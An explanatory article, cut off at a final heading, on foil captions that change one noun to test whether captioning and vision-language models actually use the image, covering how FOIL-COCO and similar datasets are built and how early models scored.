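# Image captions with one false noun, and what they show about whether captioning models use the image

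## What is a caption with one false noun, and what can it test?

A foil caption is a true description of a photograph with one word changed, so that the sentence still reads well but no longer fits the picture. Researchers use such captions to test whether software that connects images with language uses the image. In *FOIL it! Find One mismatch between Image and Language caption*, Shekhar, Pezzelle and colleagues (2017) give the example of a photograph of cyclists approaching a bird, with the caption altered to say they are approaching a dog. The altered caption is plausible, since cyclists often meet dogs, but anyone who looks at the photograph can find the mistake. The original noun, "bird", is called the target word, and its replacement, "dog", is the foil word. The same group's dataset, FOIL-COCO, pairs 297,268 true captions with foils and remains the best-known collection of its kind.

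### How a captioning model scores a sentence

A captioning model takes an image and writes a description of it word by word. *Show and Tell* (Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues, 2014) describes an influential early model made of two neural networks. The first turns the image into a list of numbers. The second starts from those numbers and gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The program picks a word, feeds it back into the second network, and repeats until it picks a special stop word. Training adjusts both networks to make the captions people wrote for the training images as probable as possible.

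The same machinery also works on a sentence that somebody else wrote. The tester reads off the probability that the model gives to each word of that sentence, in order, and multiplies the results:

P(caption | image) = P(word 1 | image) × P(word 2 | image, word 1) × … × P(last word | image, all earlier words)

*Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses this product to measure how well a caption matches an image. Computing it is faster than generating a caption because the model already has the whole sentence and can calculate all the factors in parallel. The product of many small numbers is tiny, so researchers usually add the factors' logarithms instead. The resulting scores are negative, and a score closer to zero means a more probable caption.

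For the cyclists, the true caption and the foil caption share every factor up to the animal. Suppose that, without useful information from the image, a model gives "dog" a probability of 0.05 at that point and "bird" 0.02. If the photograph raises "bird" above "dog", the image is the reason the model favors the true caption. If the probabilities don't change, the model gives the higher probability to the false caption because dogs appear more often than birds in sentences about cyclists.

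### Why a fluent caption is weak evidence

The same objects tend to appear together in photographs. Kitchens have ovens, and a man riding a wave is nearly always on a surfboard, so a model can name the surfboard after detecting little more than the sea. Devlin, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Language Models for Image Captioning*, measured how much one captioning model of that period relied on stock sentences. Of its captions for 20,244 test images, 60.3% also appeared in the training data, and only 33.1% were unique. For captions written by people, the figures were 4.8% and 99.4%. One of the model's stock sentences was "a close up of a plate of food", which fits many photographs.

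Devlin, Gupta and colleagues (2015), in *Exploring Nearest Neighbor Approaches for Image Captioning*, then tested a program that reused existing captions instead of writing new ones. It found the training photographs most similar to a new one, pooled their captions, and returned the caption that had most in common with the rest. On most automatic measures, these borrowed captions ranked second or third against seven systems that wrote their own. They did less well with human judges, who rated 27.6% of them at least as good as a person's, compared with 34.0% for a system that wrote new captions. These results don't show that captioning models ignored the image, because the borrowing program also needed the image to find similar photographs. But a rough match to the scene was enough to produce a respectable caption, so a respectable caption is little evidence of what else a model took from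 the image.

Models have improved greatly since 2015, but the difficulty has grown. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, by asking questions about an image without attaching one. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time, in words indistinguishable from a description of a real picture. Fluent detail therefore doesn't prove that a model is using an image, though the experiment doesn't show how closely these models follow an image they do receive.

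A tester wants to measure grounding, the degree to which a model's output depends on what the image shows. Accuracy is a poor measure of grounding. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan and Walter (2026) removed a substantial share of the image data from a set of open-source models and found that accuracy on a widely used hallucination benchmark fell only very slightly. Even when a model's answer stayed the same, its internal support for that answer could weaken.

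Grounding and the language prior can favour different captions. The language prior is how probable a sentence is to a model before it takes the image into account. Lin and colleagues give the example of "people are cooking in a kitchen" and "people are posing in a kitchen". The first has a slightly higher prior probability whatever the photograph shows, and their proposed correction divides out that advantage.

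Researchers measure how much of a test the language prior alone can pass by running a text-only baseline, a model that receives the captions but no image. In *Focused Evaluation for Image Description with Binary Forced-Choice Tasks*, Hodosh and Hockenmaier (2016) swapped the people in a caption, so that a man holding a child became a child holding a man, and tested whether models could pick the true version. A captioning model with the image picked correctly 69.3% of the time. A crude text-only model, based only on how often one word follows another, reached 69.8%. Without the baseline, the captioning model's score would look like evidence that it partly understood the photographs.

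No single correction for the prior suits every test, because accuracy without the image varies so much between tests. *MMGist* (2026) reports text-only accuracy of 66.7% on AI2D, a benchmark of questions about diagrams. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), open models answered 40–69% of the basic questions with the image and 5–9% without it.

### What changing one noun isolates

When a tester changes a single noun in a caption, the tester knows in advance where the error is, and the rest of the sentence is unchanged. Shekhar and colleagues discuss an earlier dataset with looser changes, in which two elephants in a grass field became a herd of giraffes in a dirt field. A model could reject that caption because of the herd, the giraffes or the dirt, and the tester couldn't tell which.

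Changing only one noun also removes the effect of caption length. Each extra word multiplies a caption's score by another number below one, so a captioning model tends to favour short captions. Hodosh and Hockenmaier had one choose between a full, correct caption and a fragment of it that named only the scene. It chose the full caption 7.4% of the time. When they made the short phrase the right answer and a long false sentence the wrong one, its accuracy rose to 94.2%. The text-only model went from 0.0% to 99.6% on the same two tasks, so the image contributed little to the change. A text-only baseline is still necessary when only one noun changes, because the two nouns may not be equally common.

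The method is also narrow, because a model that catches the false noun "dog" may still be unable to tell who is chasing whom. *VALSE* (Parcalabescu, Cafagna and colleagues, 2021) also includes foils for counts, spatial relations, actions and pronouns. The model that did best overall chose the true caption over the foil in 86.9% of pairs from FOIL-COCO, but in only 67.7% of pairs that differed in a spatial relation and 58.9% of pairs in which two participants in an action were swapped.

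Researchers sometimes call foil captions adversarial. In computer vision, that word usually describes an image whose pixels someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model gives a wrong answer. With foil captions, the image is unchanged and the difficulty comes from the choice of text. Out of several possible false captions, Shekhar and colleagues kept the one to which a captioning model assigned the highest probability. A wrong caption made close to the right one is also called a hard negative, especially in training. Captions called adversarial are not always difficult to reject, however. Lin and colleagues also use the term for captions with scrambled word order, which a text-only model can often reject because no one would write them.

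### Four ways to put the question

A tester can give a model four tasks with a foil caption. Shekhar and colleagues set three of them, and the fourth, forced choice, follows the design of Hodosh and Hockenmaier.

| Task | What the model receives | What it must return | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single judgement | Image and one caption | True or false | 50% |
| Forced choice | Image, true caption and foil caption | The true caption | 50% |
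| Pointing | Image and foil caption | The foil word | 23.25% among nouns, 15.87% among all content words |
| Correction | Image, foil caption and foil word | The target word, from a list | 1.38% |

Asking a model to point out the false noun helps catch cases where it rejects a false caption for the wrong reason. Correcting the noun is the task closest to captioning, because the model has to name what is in the image.

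Single judgement and forced choice look like two versions of one test, and the difference between them matters a good deal. A captioning model returns a score and no verdict. To get a single judgement out of it, the tester has to set a threshold and count every caption above it as true. Forced choice needs no threshold, only a comparison of two scores for the same image. The following scores are invented:

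| Photograph | Score of true caption | Score of foil caption |
|---|---|---|
| Man on a surfboard | −9 | −12 |
| Cat on a bed | −14 | −17 |
| Bus beside a market stall | −20 | −23 |
| Cyclists approaching a bird | −31 | −34 |

The true caption scores higher than its foil in every row, so forced-choice accuracy is 100%. Yet no single threshold separates all the true captions from the foils. A threshold of −10 accepts the surfer's true caption and rejects the other three true captions along with all the foils. A threshold of −32 accepts every true caption and three of the four foils. Both classify five of the eight captions correctly, or 62.5%, and no other threshold does better. Scores differ more between photographs than within a pair, because long captions and unusual scenes get low scores whether or not the caption is true. If a threshold classifies every caption correctly, every pair must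 also be ranked correctly, but the reverse does not hold.

Real models show the same gap. Parcalabescu and colleagues tested several on items from FOIL-COCO with both methods. They computed a third measure, the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly drawn true caption scores higher than a randomly drawn foil. The two captions usually belong to different photographs.

| Model | Forced choice, same image | True against foil, any image | Single judgement |
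|---|---|---|---|
| ViLBERT | 86.9% | 75.2% | 55.9% |
| LXMERT | 87.1% | 76.9% | 70.8% |
| ViLBERT 12-in-1 | 86.9% | 81.0% | 71.5% |

The three models are indistinguishable on forced choice. On single judgement, ViLBERT falls almost to chance because it accepted nearly every caption and recognised only 12.9% of the foils. Part of this loss comes from comparing scores across photographs, which a better threshold could not fix, and the rest comes from a badly placed threshold. Both problems affect anyone screening captions for errors, because they seldom have a true caption to compare. *Human-Grounded Calibration for Long-Text Image-Text Congruence in Vision-Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction for longer texts, where a score can keep the order that retrieval needs and still put the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable in the wrong place.

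When models answer in words, testers often run forced choice differently, by putting both captions into the prompt and asking which is right. *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?* (2024) calls this the more permissive test because the model has both sentences in its input. Since the captions differ in only one word, the model can tell where the error must be and need only check that word against the image.

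### Writing captions and scoring them

Much of the evidence on foil captions comes from models that cannot write captions. A contrastive model such as CLIP turns an image and a text into two points in a shared space and scores how close they are. Parcalabescu and colleagues could test it only by comparing its scores for a true caption and its foil. In the same tests, ViLBERT and LXMERT took the image and sentence together and returned a score for whether they matched. A captioning model can both write captions and score them, because the probabilities it uses to write also serve as scores. A tester can also ask a current general-purpose model whether a caption is true, but a written "yes" is a different measurement from the probability of the caption.

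Results from one kind do not carry over to the other. Hodosh and Hockenmaier compared a captioning model with a ranking model, an early relative of CLIP, both trained on the same photographs. When the wrong caption was a real sentence about another photograph with the same kind of person in it, the ranking model chose correctly 89.9% of the time and the captioning model 56.5%. When the wrong caption was the original caption with the person replaced, which is closer to a foil, the captioning model scored 85.2% and the ranking model 79.4%. But the text-only baseline scored 83.0% on that task, so most of what the captioning model achieved was possible without the image.

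The first results on FOIL-COCO have the same limitation. Shekhar and colleagues tested three published systems. Two were visual question answering models used to classify captions. The third was a captioning model, but unlike an ordinary one, it predicts a missing word using the words after it as well as those before it.

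## How is a plausible false caption made?

A foil caption must be false of the image, read naturally, and differ from the true caption in only one noun. A person could write a few dozen by hand, but FOIL-COCO has hundreds of thousands, so researchers needed rules that a program could follow. A rule that helps with one of these requirements often makes another harder to meet.

Gupta, Vahdat and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Learning for Weakly Supervised Phrase Grounding*, use the caption "A man is walking on a beach" as an example. Replacing "man" with "woman" makes the caption false but still natural. Replacing it with "car" gives a false caption that nobody would write, and replacing it with "person" gives a natural caption that is still true. A good substitute has to be similar enough to the original noun to fit the sentence, yet different enough that both words can't describe the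 same thing.

Two of the three systems that Shekhar and colleagues tested accepted false captions more often when the false noun was closer in meaning to the original. Anyone designing a difficult test therefore has a reason to choose similar nouns, such as "truck" for "van". But similar nouns are also the most likely to leave the caption true, or close enough to true that most people would accept it.

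Changing one word in a caption can require changing another to keep it grammatical. If "dog" replaces "elephant" in "an elephant", "an" must become "a". Shi, Mao and colleagues (2018) met a similar problem in *Learning Visually-Grounded Semantics from Contrastive Adversarial Samples* when they changed numbers instead of nouns. Their program turned "a cat" into "five cats", which changes the noun's ending as well as the number. When a model trained on these captions improved, they needed another experiment to find out whether it could distinguish different numbers or only singular from plural.

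### FOIL-COCO in four steps

FOIL-COCO starts from COCO (Common Objects in Context), a Microsoft collection of photographs. The 2014 version has 123,287 images, each with at least five captions written by crowd workers. COCO also records which of 91 common kinds of object appear in each photograph, and groups these kinds into 11 supercategories, such as animals and vehicles.

Shekhar and colleagues first listed the permitted swaps. They left out categories whose names have more than one word, such as "traffic light", which reduced the 91 categories to 73. They then paired every remaining noun with every other noun in its supercategory, so "bird" could become "dog" and "bicycle" could become "car". The reverse swap, "dog" to "bird", counts separately, so a supercategory with n nouns gives n × (n − 1) swaps. The ten animals give 90 swaps, the eight vehicles 56 and the two outdoor objects 2.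 The total for all 11 supercategories is 472.

Pairing nouns within a supercategory keeps them roughly similar. It also avoids the mistake of replacing "man" with "person", because the program never replaces an animal's name with the word "animal". But some pairs are much more similar than others. A careless viewer might miss "backpack" changed to "handbag", while other swaps change "boat" to "airplane" and "drier" to "scissors".

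If the same swaps appeared in the training and test parts of the dataset, a model could learn which replacements were common instead of learning to check the image. Shekhar and colleagues therefore divided the 472 swaps at random within each supercategory, with 256 for training and 216 for testing. Only the combinations of nouns are new at test time. The training swaps replace 72 of the 73 nouns, and the test swaps replace all 73. A split of this kind can still leave other clues in the wording.

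The program replaces a noun only if it occurs in more than one of the captions for that photograph. This is meant to limit changes to objects that are easy to see, since something that only one of five people mentioned may be small or doubtful. The program also rejects any foil word that appears among COCO's labels for the photograph, so "dog" cannot be the foil word if the labels list a dog.

The label check helps meet the first requirement, but it also makes the test easier in one respect. If the labels are complete, every foil word names something absent from the photograph. A model that could list the objects in an image would catch every foil without working out how those objects relate to each other. Suppose a cat lies on a bed and a dog lies on the floor. "A dog on a bed" is false and would be a harder foil, but the label check excludes it.

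**Keeping the hardest foil.** These rules left about 3.3 million candidates. To choose among them, Shekhar and colleagues used Neuraltalk, a captioning model by Karpathy and Fei-Fei from 2015 that had learned from COCO's captions. They gave it the image and each candidate caption, and computed its loss, a number that grows as the caption departs from what the model would predict. Their score for a candidate is:

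P(caption | image, dataset) = 1 − loss

Only the order matters here, and the candidate with the smallest loss wins. About one candidate in eleven survived.

| | Training part | Test part |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted swaps | 256 | 216 |
| Candidate foils after the label check | 2,229,899 | 1,097,012 |
| Foils kept | 197,788 | 99,480 |
| Photographs | 65,697 | 32,150 |

Together, the two parts make up the full dataset of 297,268 foils on 97,847 photographs, or about three per photograph. The other fifth of COCO's photographs have no foils, presumably because no noun in their captions passed the checks. All 472 swaps still occur among the kept foils.

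This last step makes implausible captions less likely. The earlier steps could produce a caption about a man riding a zebra down a city street, but a captioning model would give that sentence a large loss, so this step seldom selects it over a more plausible candidate. The choice depends on the probabilities that one model from 2015 assigned, and a newer model might lead to a different choice.

### One caption through all four steps

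Suppose a photograph from the test set has the caption "A man on a bicycle rides towards a bird". Three of its five captions mention a bicycle and two mention a bird. COCO labels the photograph with person, bicycle, bird and car, the last because a car is parked at the roadside. The photograph and the division of the swaps are invented, but the nouns in the first row are COCO's own.

| After this step | Possible replacements for "bird" | Possible replacements for "bicycle" |
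|---|---|---|
| Pairing | bear, cat, cow, dog, elephant, giraffe, horse, sheep, zebra | airplane, boat, bus, car, motorcycle, train, truck |
| Splitting (test swaps only) | cow, dog, sheep, zebra | car, motorcycle, train |
| Checking the photograph | cow, dog, sheep, zebra | motorcycle, train |
| Keeping the hardest | dog | none |

The program starts with sixteen possible foils and sets aside the training swaps, which leaves seven. It then removes "car" because the image contains a parked car, leaving six sentences. Neuraltalk computes a loss for each, and the sentence with the smallest loss becomes the foil. In this case, that could be "A man on a bicycle rides towards a dog".

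The program only matches words, so it does not detect when annotators use different words for the same thing. If one of the two people who wrote "bird" had written "pigeon" instead, "bird" would occur in only one caption and the program would not replace it. It would then have to make the foil by replacing "bicycle", most likely with "motorcycle".

### Borrowing captions from other photographs

In *Understanding Image and Text Simultaneously*, a year before FOIL-COCO, Ding, Goodman and colleagues (2016) made false captions from COCO without changing a word. They took a true caption and looked for similar ones that people had written about other photographs. These "decoys" read naturally because a person wrote each one.

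To find decoys, they measured similarity in two ways. One measure turns each sentence into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings end up close together. The other, BLEU, counts shared words and phrases. For each true caption, the program took the 500 nearest captions by meaning and scored them as follows:

- if the overlap in wording is 0.5 or more, the score is 0
- otherwise, the score is 0.3 × similarity in meaning + 0.7 × overlap in wording

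The four captions with the highest scores became the decoys. The 0.5 cut-off is there because COCO has many photographs of the same few activities, so a caption worded almost like the original might also describe the original's image. The method produced 574,315 test items, each with one original caption and four decoys.

A cut-off on overlap with the true caption can make a decoy false only by making it different, so decoys end up differing from it in several ways. One such decoy replaced two elephants in a grass field with a herd of giraffes in a dirt field. Another decoy for the same photograph has "animals" gathering in a dirt field. Elephants are animals, so the dirt is the only error, although "animals" is an odd word for a picture filled with elephants.

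Some decoys are true. Raters had to pick the best of five captions, so more than one could be true. For the elephant photograph, one option was "a pack of elephants standing next to each other". The only faults listed in the instructions to raters are that "pack" is vague and that the caption leaves out the grass.

Ding and colleagues had three raters answer each of 1,000 items. At least two of the three chose the original caption in 82.8% of items, and no rater chose it in 6.9%. They estimated that people could not find the answer to between 10% and 15% of the items, and they suspected that some decoys fitted the photograph as well as the original caption did.

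Shekhar and colleagues had three people judge each of 984 image-caption pairs from FOIL-COCO, and the majority was correct on 92.9% of them. Part of the difference between this result and Ding and colleagues' comes from the task, because FOIL-COCO's raters judged one caption as true or false, while Ding and colleagues' raters chose among five. Still, changing one word and checking it against the image's labels controls what is false much better than borrowing a caption from another image.

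### Rules that need no object labels

FOIL-COCO's method works only for photographs with object labels, and it can use only the nouns on the label list. Two later groups chose substitutes from the text alone. Both needed many false captions for each true one to train models.

Shi and colleagues took the main noun of every noun phrase in COCO's captions and kept those that occurred more than 200 times and had a concreteness score above 0.6, because objects are easier to photograph than ideas. Any noun on the resulting list could replace any other unless WordNet, a database of how word meanings are related, listed one as a broader term for the other. "A person feeding a cat with a banana" could therefore become "A person feeding a dog with a banana", but not "A person feeding an animal with a banana", which would still be true because a cat is an animal.

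The WordNet check serves the same purpose as COCO's supercategories, but it works for any frequent noun rather than only 73. The rule does little to ensure that the sentence reads naturally. As Shi and colleagues describe it, the program could write that a person is feeding a table with a banana. It also doesn't check the photograph, so if a dog is eating from the same banana, a caption about the dog that was meant to be false would be true.

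Gupta and colleagues started from naturalness instead. They hid one noun in a caption and asked BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, for the 30 words most likely to fit the gap. These words suit the sentence, but they usually include the original noun, its synonyms and its broader terms. To push those down the list, the program shows BERT the full caption with the original noun in place, and asks how probable each candidate is at that position now. It then ranks the candidates by this ratio:

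p(candidate | rest of caption) ÷ q(candidate | original noun, rest of caption)

The top line is high for a word that fits the sentence. The bottom line is high for a word that BERT still considers likely when it can see the original noun, and Gupta and colleagues treat that as a sign that the word would leave the caption true. With invented probabilities, the candidates for "man" in the beach caption might come out like this:

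| Candidate | Probability with "man" hidden | Probability with "man" visible | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| woman | 0.10 | 0.01 | 10 |
| boy | 0.04 | 0.005 | 8 |
| person | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 |
| man | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.33 |

The program keeps the 25 candidates with the highest ratios and discards the other five. Gupta and colleagues print some of the kept and rejected words, which show how well the method works.

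| Noun in the caption | Some of the words kept | Words rejected |
|---|---|---|
| newspaper, which a man is reading at a counter | menu, books, phone, bible, tablet | newspaper, paper, journal, article, magazine |
| fence, beside a man on a bike | bench, pole, statue, door, piano | fence, gate, wall, railing, screen |
| woman, sitting at a table of food | boy, gentleman, nurse, waiter, priest | woman, female, person, face, lady |

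Most of the rejections are right, because "paper", "female" and "person" would all have left the caption true. But the method also rejects "magazine" and "wall", which would have made false captions that are hard to catch. It treats them as synonyms because they are so similar to the original nouns. It also keeps some words that could leave the caption true. "Nurse" is neither a synonym of "woman" nor a broader term for it, yet the woman at the table may be a nurse. WordNet's list of broader and narrower terms would not catch this either. And because the program always discards exactly five words, at least three synonyms will remain for a noun that has eight close ones.

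### Foils for objects outside COCO

All of FOIL-COCO's swaps come from one short list of nouns, so a program that knows the list has an advantage. Petryk, Chan and colleagues (2024) found evidence of this in *ALOHa*, where they compared two tools for detecting objects that a caption mentions but the image doesn't contain. The older tool, CHAIR, matches the caption's words against COCO's object names, while their own tool, also called ALOHa, uses a language model to pick out the objects. CHAIR did better on FOIL-COCO, and Petryk and colleagues attribute this to the way the dataset replaces COCO's own object names with others chosen by hand.

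A second set, nocaps-FOIL, makes the same kind of swap in captions from nocaps, a collection made to test captioning models on objects that COCO doesn't cover. CHAIR found no errors in these foils because its list didn't include the necessary words. A tool's success on the original foils therefore depends partly on whether it shares their vocabulary.

The newer set, nocaps-FOIL, has 5,000 image-caption pairs, according to Gomes, Martins and Zerva (2025) in *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration*. The test part of FOIL-COCO has 198,960. Both counts include true captions and foils. Some nocaps-FOIL captions are about familiar COCO objects and others are about new ones, so a tester can compare a model's results on the two.

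### Asking a large language model

Written instructions to a large language model can replace most of these rules. *VIRTUE* (Wang, Tateishi et al., 2025) used GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023 that accepts images, to build a dataset called SCaR. Each item has a photograph with a box around one object, a true caption for that object and nine false ones. Three of the false captions change the object, three its relation to its surroundings, and three the scene.

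The prompt gives GPT-4V the photograph, the existing caption, the object's category and the coordinates of the box. It first asks for a true caption that names an object, a relation and a scene, and tells the model to reuse the existing caption if it already has all three. For the false captions that change the object, the main instructions are:

- keep the rest of the caption, and choose an object that could plausibly be there
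- do not use synonyms, or broader or narrower terms
- choose from a clearly different category, so that "mug" or "plate" does not replace "bowl"
- vary the objects, and do not fall back on "cat", "dog" or "chair" every time

One example in the prompt replaces a traffic light above a crosswalk with a stop sign, a street lamp and a billboard.

After GPT-4V replaced "traffic light" with "stoplight" in early trials, Wang and colleagues told it to choose a noun from a different category, to make sure the captions were false. This is nearly the reverse of the rule for FOIL-COCO, where Shekhar and colleagues swapped nouns only within a category to make the foils hard.

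GPT-4V didn't always follow its instructions. In a second prompt, Wang and colleagues asked it to check the captions and gave "cat" and "dog" as an example of an invalid swap. Yet one of their published examples has a cat in front of a computer screen, and its false captions replace the cat with a dog, a rabbit and a parrot. These captions still work, since a dog is not a cat and could sit in front of a screen. But they show that a model may not follow a rule in its prompt, so someone has to inspect the results.

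After GPT-4V's own check, Wang and colleagues used a program with WordNet to discard items with synonyms. Two people then reviewed the evaluation items and removed any that either of them found ambiguous, about 11% of those that had passed both automatic checks. That figure covers problems with relations and scenes as well as objects. Nobody reviewed the 957,714 training items this way.

Instructions can also allow more than one word to change. For *BEiTScore*, a tool that rates captions, Gomes, Martins and Zerva (2026) had two language models write false captions. They told the models to replace some of the nouns or adjectives, including colours, materials and settings, with incorrect ones, to vary the changes within each caption, and to keep the original's structure and fluency. This suited their aim of collecting examples of many errors in long descriptions, but it gives up the advantage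 of knowing where the error is.

The prompts also differ in whether they include the image. GPT-4o, which wrote the test captions, received the image. Qwen3, which wrote the training captions, received only the original caption, so it could change the caption but could not check that the new version was false of the photograph. If it can't find a fluent change, Qwen3 is instructed to return the original caption, which is true.

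### When the false caption is true

Every method here can produce a foil that is true. In FOIL-COCO, this can happen most obviously when COCO's labels leave out an object. If the photograph contains a dog that the labels don't list, the program treats "dog" as a safe foil word. The final step, the search for the hardest foil, could make this worse. Neuraltalk takes the image into account, so it may give the caption about a dog a high probability because there is a dog in the picture, and the search can then favour that caption. Shekhar and colleagues don't report how often this happens.

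If a substitute is not checked against the image, it can be true by coincidence. One of Gupta and colleagues' captions describes a man with shorts and a hat, and the substitutes their program kept include "glasses" and "beard". The man may well have both, in which case the caption with "glasses" would describe something the original annotator left out.

Shekhar and colleagues looked at the FOIL-COCO foils that all three human raters had accepted as correct. One read "A cat laying on a bed next to an opened keyboard", where the original had "laptop". A keyboard is part of a laptop, so the caption is imprecise but hardly false. The two nouns belong to the same supercategory, and neither is a general term for the other, so no rule about word meanings would have stopped the swap.

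Another accepted foil read "Blue and banana large birds on tree with metal pot". The original caption had "orange", meaning the colour. The program matched the word to COCO's category for the fruit and replaced it with another fruit. None of the four steps checks whether the word is a noun in that sentence. The raters evidently took "banana" as an odd way of saying yellow or orange, and accepted the caption.

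The original captions can also be wrong. When every rater rejected an original, Shekhar and colleagues nearly always agreed with them. One such caption called a bicycle a motorcycle. A forced choice between that caption and its foil may have no correct answer.

A majority of raters rejected 94.5% of the foils, and when raters correctly rejected a foil, the majority also marked the false word in 97% of cases. If the majority failed to reject 5.5% of the foils in the test part too, that would be about 5,500 captions. Some of these would reflect careless judgements and others would be invalid foils, but the published figures don't separate the two. A model that rejects 98% of the foils therefore agrees with the dataset's labels more often than people do, and it may be rejecting some captions that a person could reasonably call true.

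## Did the first captioning models notice the wrong noun?

The first evidence came a year before FOIL-COCO, from forced-choice tests that Hodosh and Hockenmaier built on Flickr30K, a collection of captioned photographs of people and animals doing things. Besides the captions in which two people changed places, they made two other sets of false captions. For "replace person", a program replaced a phrase that named a person with another such phrase, drawn at random from the training captions. For "replace scene", it did the same with the place, so two dogs playing on a beach became two dogs playing on frozen tundra.

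| | Replace person | Replace scene |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 5,816 | 2,513 |
| Captioning model | 85.2% | 85.2% |
| Bigram model (word pairs only, no image) | 83.0% | 77.5% |
| Difference | 2.2 points | 7.7 points |

The image seems to have helped with places but hardly at all with people. On the person task, the captioning model got only about 128 more pairs right than a model that never received a photograph. Hodosh and Hockenmaier concluded that the models relied heavily on the overall look of an image, which helps to tell a beach from tundra but is less useful for telling one person from another. Three models that rank captions instead of writing them showed a similar pattern. All three beat the bigram model by 9 to 12 points on scenes, but two did worse than it on people.

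The difference between the two models is only a rough measure of what the image contributed. The captioning model had learned from COCO's captions, while the bigram model had learned from Flickr30K's own, which gave it an advantage on this test. But a neural network usually predicts text better than a count of word pairs does, even without an image. Running the same captioning model with and without the photograph would have been a better comparison. The scoring method also affected the results. When Hodosh and Hockenmaier averaged each caption's probability over its words, accuracy on people fell to 74.0% for the captioning model and 69.9% for the bigram model.

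Both tests replaced whole phrases, and a random phrase seldom fits its new sentence. In one pair, a dog was trying to drink from "a jet of water" in the true caption and from "your local brewery" in the false one. The program also never checked that a new person phrase was false, so it could have replaced "a man" with "a guy", leaving a pair with no right answer. But for scenes, it avoided phrases whose main nouns occurred together in the training data. In a conference talk on FOIL-COCO, Shekhar and colleagues objected that several words changed at once. They also thought choosing between two captions was easier than judging one.

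### One captioning model among five systems

Shekhar and colleagues tested five systems on FOIL-COCO, and only one of them, which they call IC-Wang, was a captioning model. Two others were baselines:

- The text-only baseline, called "Blind", is an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sentence word by word and keeps a running memory of it.
- CNN+LSTM adds a second network that turns the image into a list of numbers. It joins that list to the one for the caption and classifies the result.

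The remaining two were visual question answering models, which normally receive an image and a question and return an answer. Here, the caption took the place of the question:

- LSTM + norm I, published by Antol and colleagues in 2015, turns image and caption into lists of 1,024 numbers each, multiplies the lists together number by number, and classifies the product.
- HieCoAtt, published by Lu and colleagues in 2016, gives different weights to different parts of the image and the caption. It alternates between the two, and works up from single words to phrases and then to the whole sentence.

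These four systems learned the task from FOIL-COCO's training set, where captions are labeled true or false. According to Shekhar and colleagues, IC-Wang had no such training, and they instead used the probabilities it had learned for writing captions.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2016) introduced the original version of this model in *Image Captioning with Deep Bidirectional LSTMs*. It writes one caption from left to right and another from right to left, then keeps the more probable one. The forward half predicts each word from the image and the earlier words, and the backward half from the image and the later words. Shekhar and colleagues adapted the model to fill a gap in the middle of a sentence, but they don't say how they combined the two predictions.

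### Single judgement

The five systems and the human raters scored as follows:

| System | True captions accepted | Foils rejected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind (no image) | 86.20% | 25.04% | 55.62% |
| CNN+LSTM | 89.16% | 32.98% | 61.07% |
| LSTM + norm I | 92.02% | 34.51% | 63.26% |
| HieCoAtt | 91.89% | 36.38% | 64.14% |
| IC-Wang | 38.98% | 45.44% | 42.21% |
| People, majority of three | 91.24% | 94.52% | 92.89% |
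| People, all three correct | 73.73% | 78.90% | 76.32% |

The two question-answering models accepted about 92% of the true captions, slightly more than people did, but also about 65% of the foils. Their overall accuracy was 63% and 64%, modestly better than the 50% they would have scored by accepting every caption. HieCoAtt uses an elaborate weighting of image and text, but scored only three points higher than CNN+LSTM, which simply joins the two as lists of numbers.

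Shekhar and colleagues took Blind's score of 55.62% as a sign that the wording of the captions revealed little about which ones were false. Madhyastha, Wang and Specia (2018) overturned that conclusion in *Defoiling Foiled Image Captions*, where they reached 89.33% from the text alone and 87.45% with their own version of CNN+LSTM. The low scores in the table are therefore a poor measure of how hard the foils were to detect.

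The human raters were 738 native English speakers. Comparing one model with a majority of three people is a little unfair to the model. All three raters were right on 751 of the 984 pairs and exactly two were right on another 163, so individual judgements were correct between 87% and 90% of the time, which is still far more often than any of the five systems.

Unlike the question-answering models, people rejected true captions more often than they accepted foils, probably because some of COCO's original captions contain misspellings. For example, the raters rejected a caption about a "drown and white dog", where the annotator had meant "brown".

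### How IC-Wang became a judge

Shekhar and colleagues didn't use a threshold to turn IC-Wang's probabilities into verdicts. Their rule compares each caption with altered versions of itself:

1. Remove one word from the caption.
2. Have the model predict a word for the gap, using the image and the remaining words.
3. Put the predicted word in the gap to make a rival caption.
4. Compute the probability of the rival.
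5. Repeat these steps for every word in the caption.
6. If the original caption has a higher probability than every rival, call it true. Otherwise, call it a foil.

The rule makes sense for the false noun itself. Suppose a caption says people on bicycles are approaching a dog, but the photograph shows a bird. A model that uses the photograph should predict "bird" when the last word is left blank, so the version with "bird" should score higher than the one with "dog".

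But the same test applies to every other word, and a correct word can fail it. Suppose the true caption is "A man on a bicycle rides towards a bird". If the model gives a slightly higher probability to the sentence with "bike" in place of "bicycle", the rule classifies the caption as a foil, although both sentences are true. The same could happen with "toward" in place of "towards".

These small risks add up over a sentence. If each word survives with probability p, independently of the others, a true caption of n words passes with probability pⁿ. For ten words that each survive nine times in ten, this is:

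0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

So the rule would reject about 65% of true captions, even though 90% of the words pass. A true 15-word caption would pass only 21% of the time. For 90% of true ten-word captions to pass, each word would have to pass about 99% of the time. The words in a real caption are not independent, but IC-Wang's actual pass rate for true captions, 38.98%, is close to the figure of about 35% in this example.

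For some models, the rule would be stricter still. Suppose that a model fills gaps and scores sentences with the same set of probabilities. Then, for any word in the gap:

P(word | other words, image) = P(whole sentence | image) ÷ P(other words | image)

The denominator is the same whichever word fills the gap, so the most probable word for the gap also gives the most probable sentence. A rival built from that word could never score lower than the original, so a caption would pass only if every word in it were the model's first choice or tied for it. This isn't exactly true of IC-Wang, because its forward and backward predictions are separate and a rival can sometimes score lower. Even so, the rule mainly tests whether a caption uses the words the model would have used, and most of the many true captions of a photograph would fail.

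### Why more foils than true captions passed

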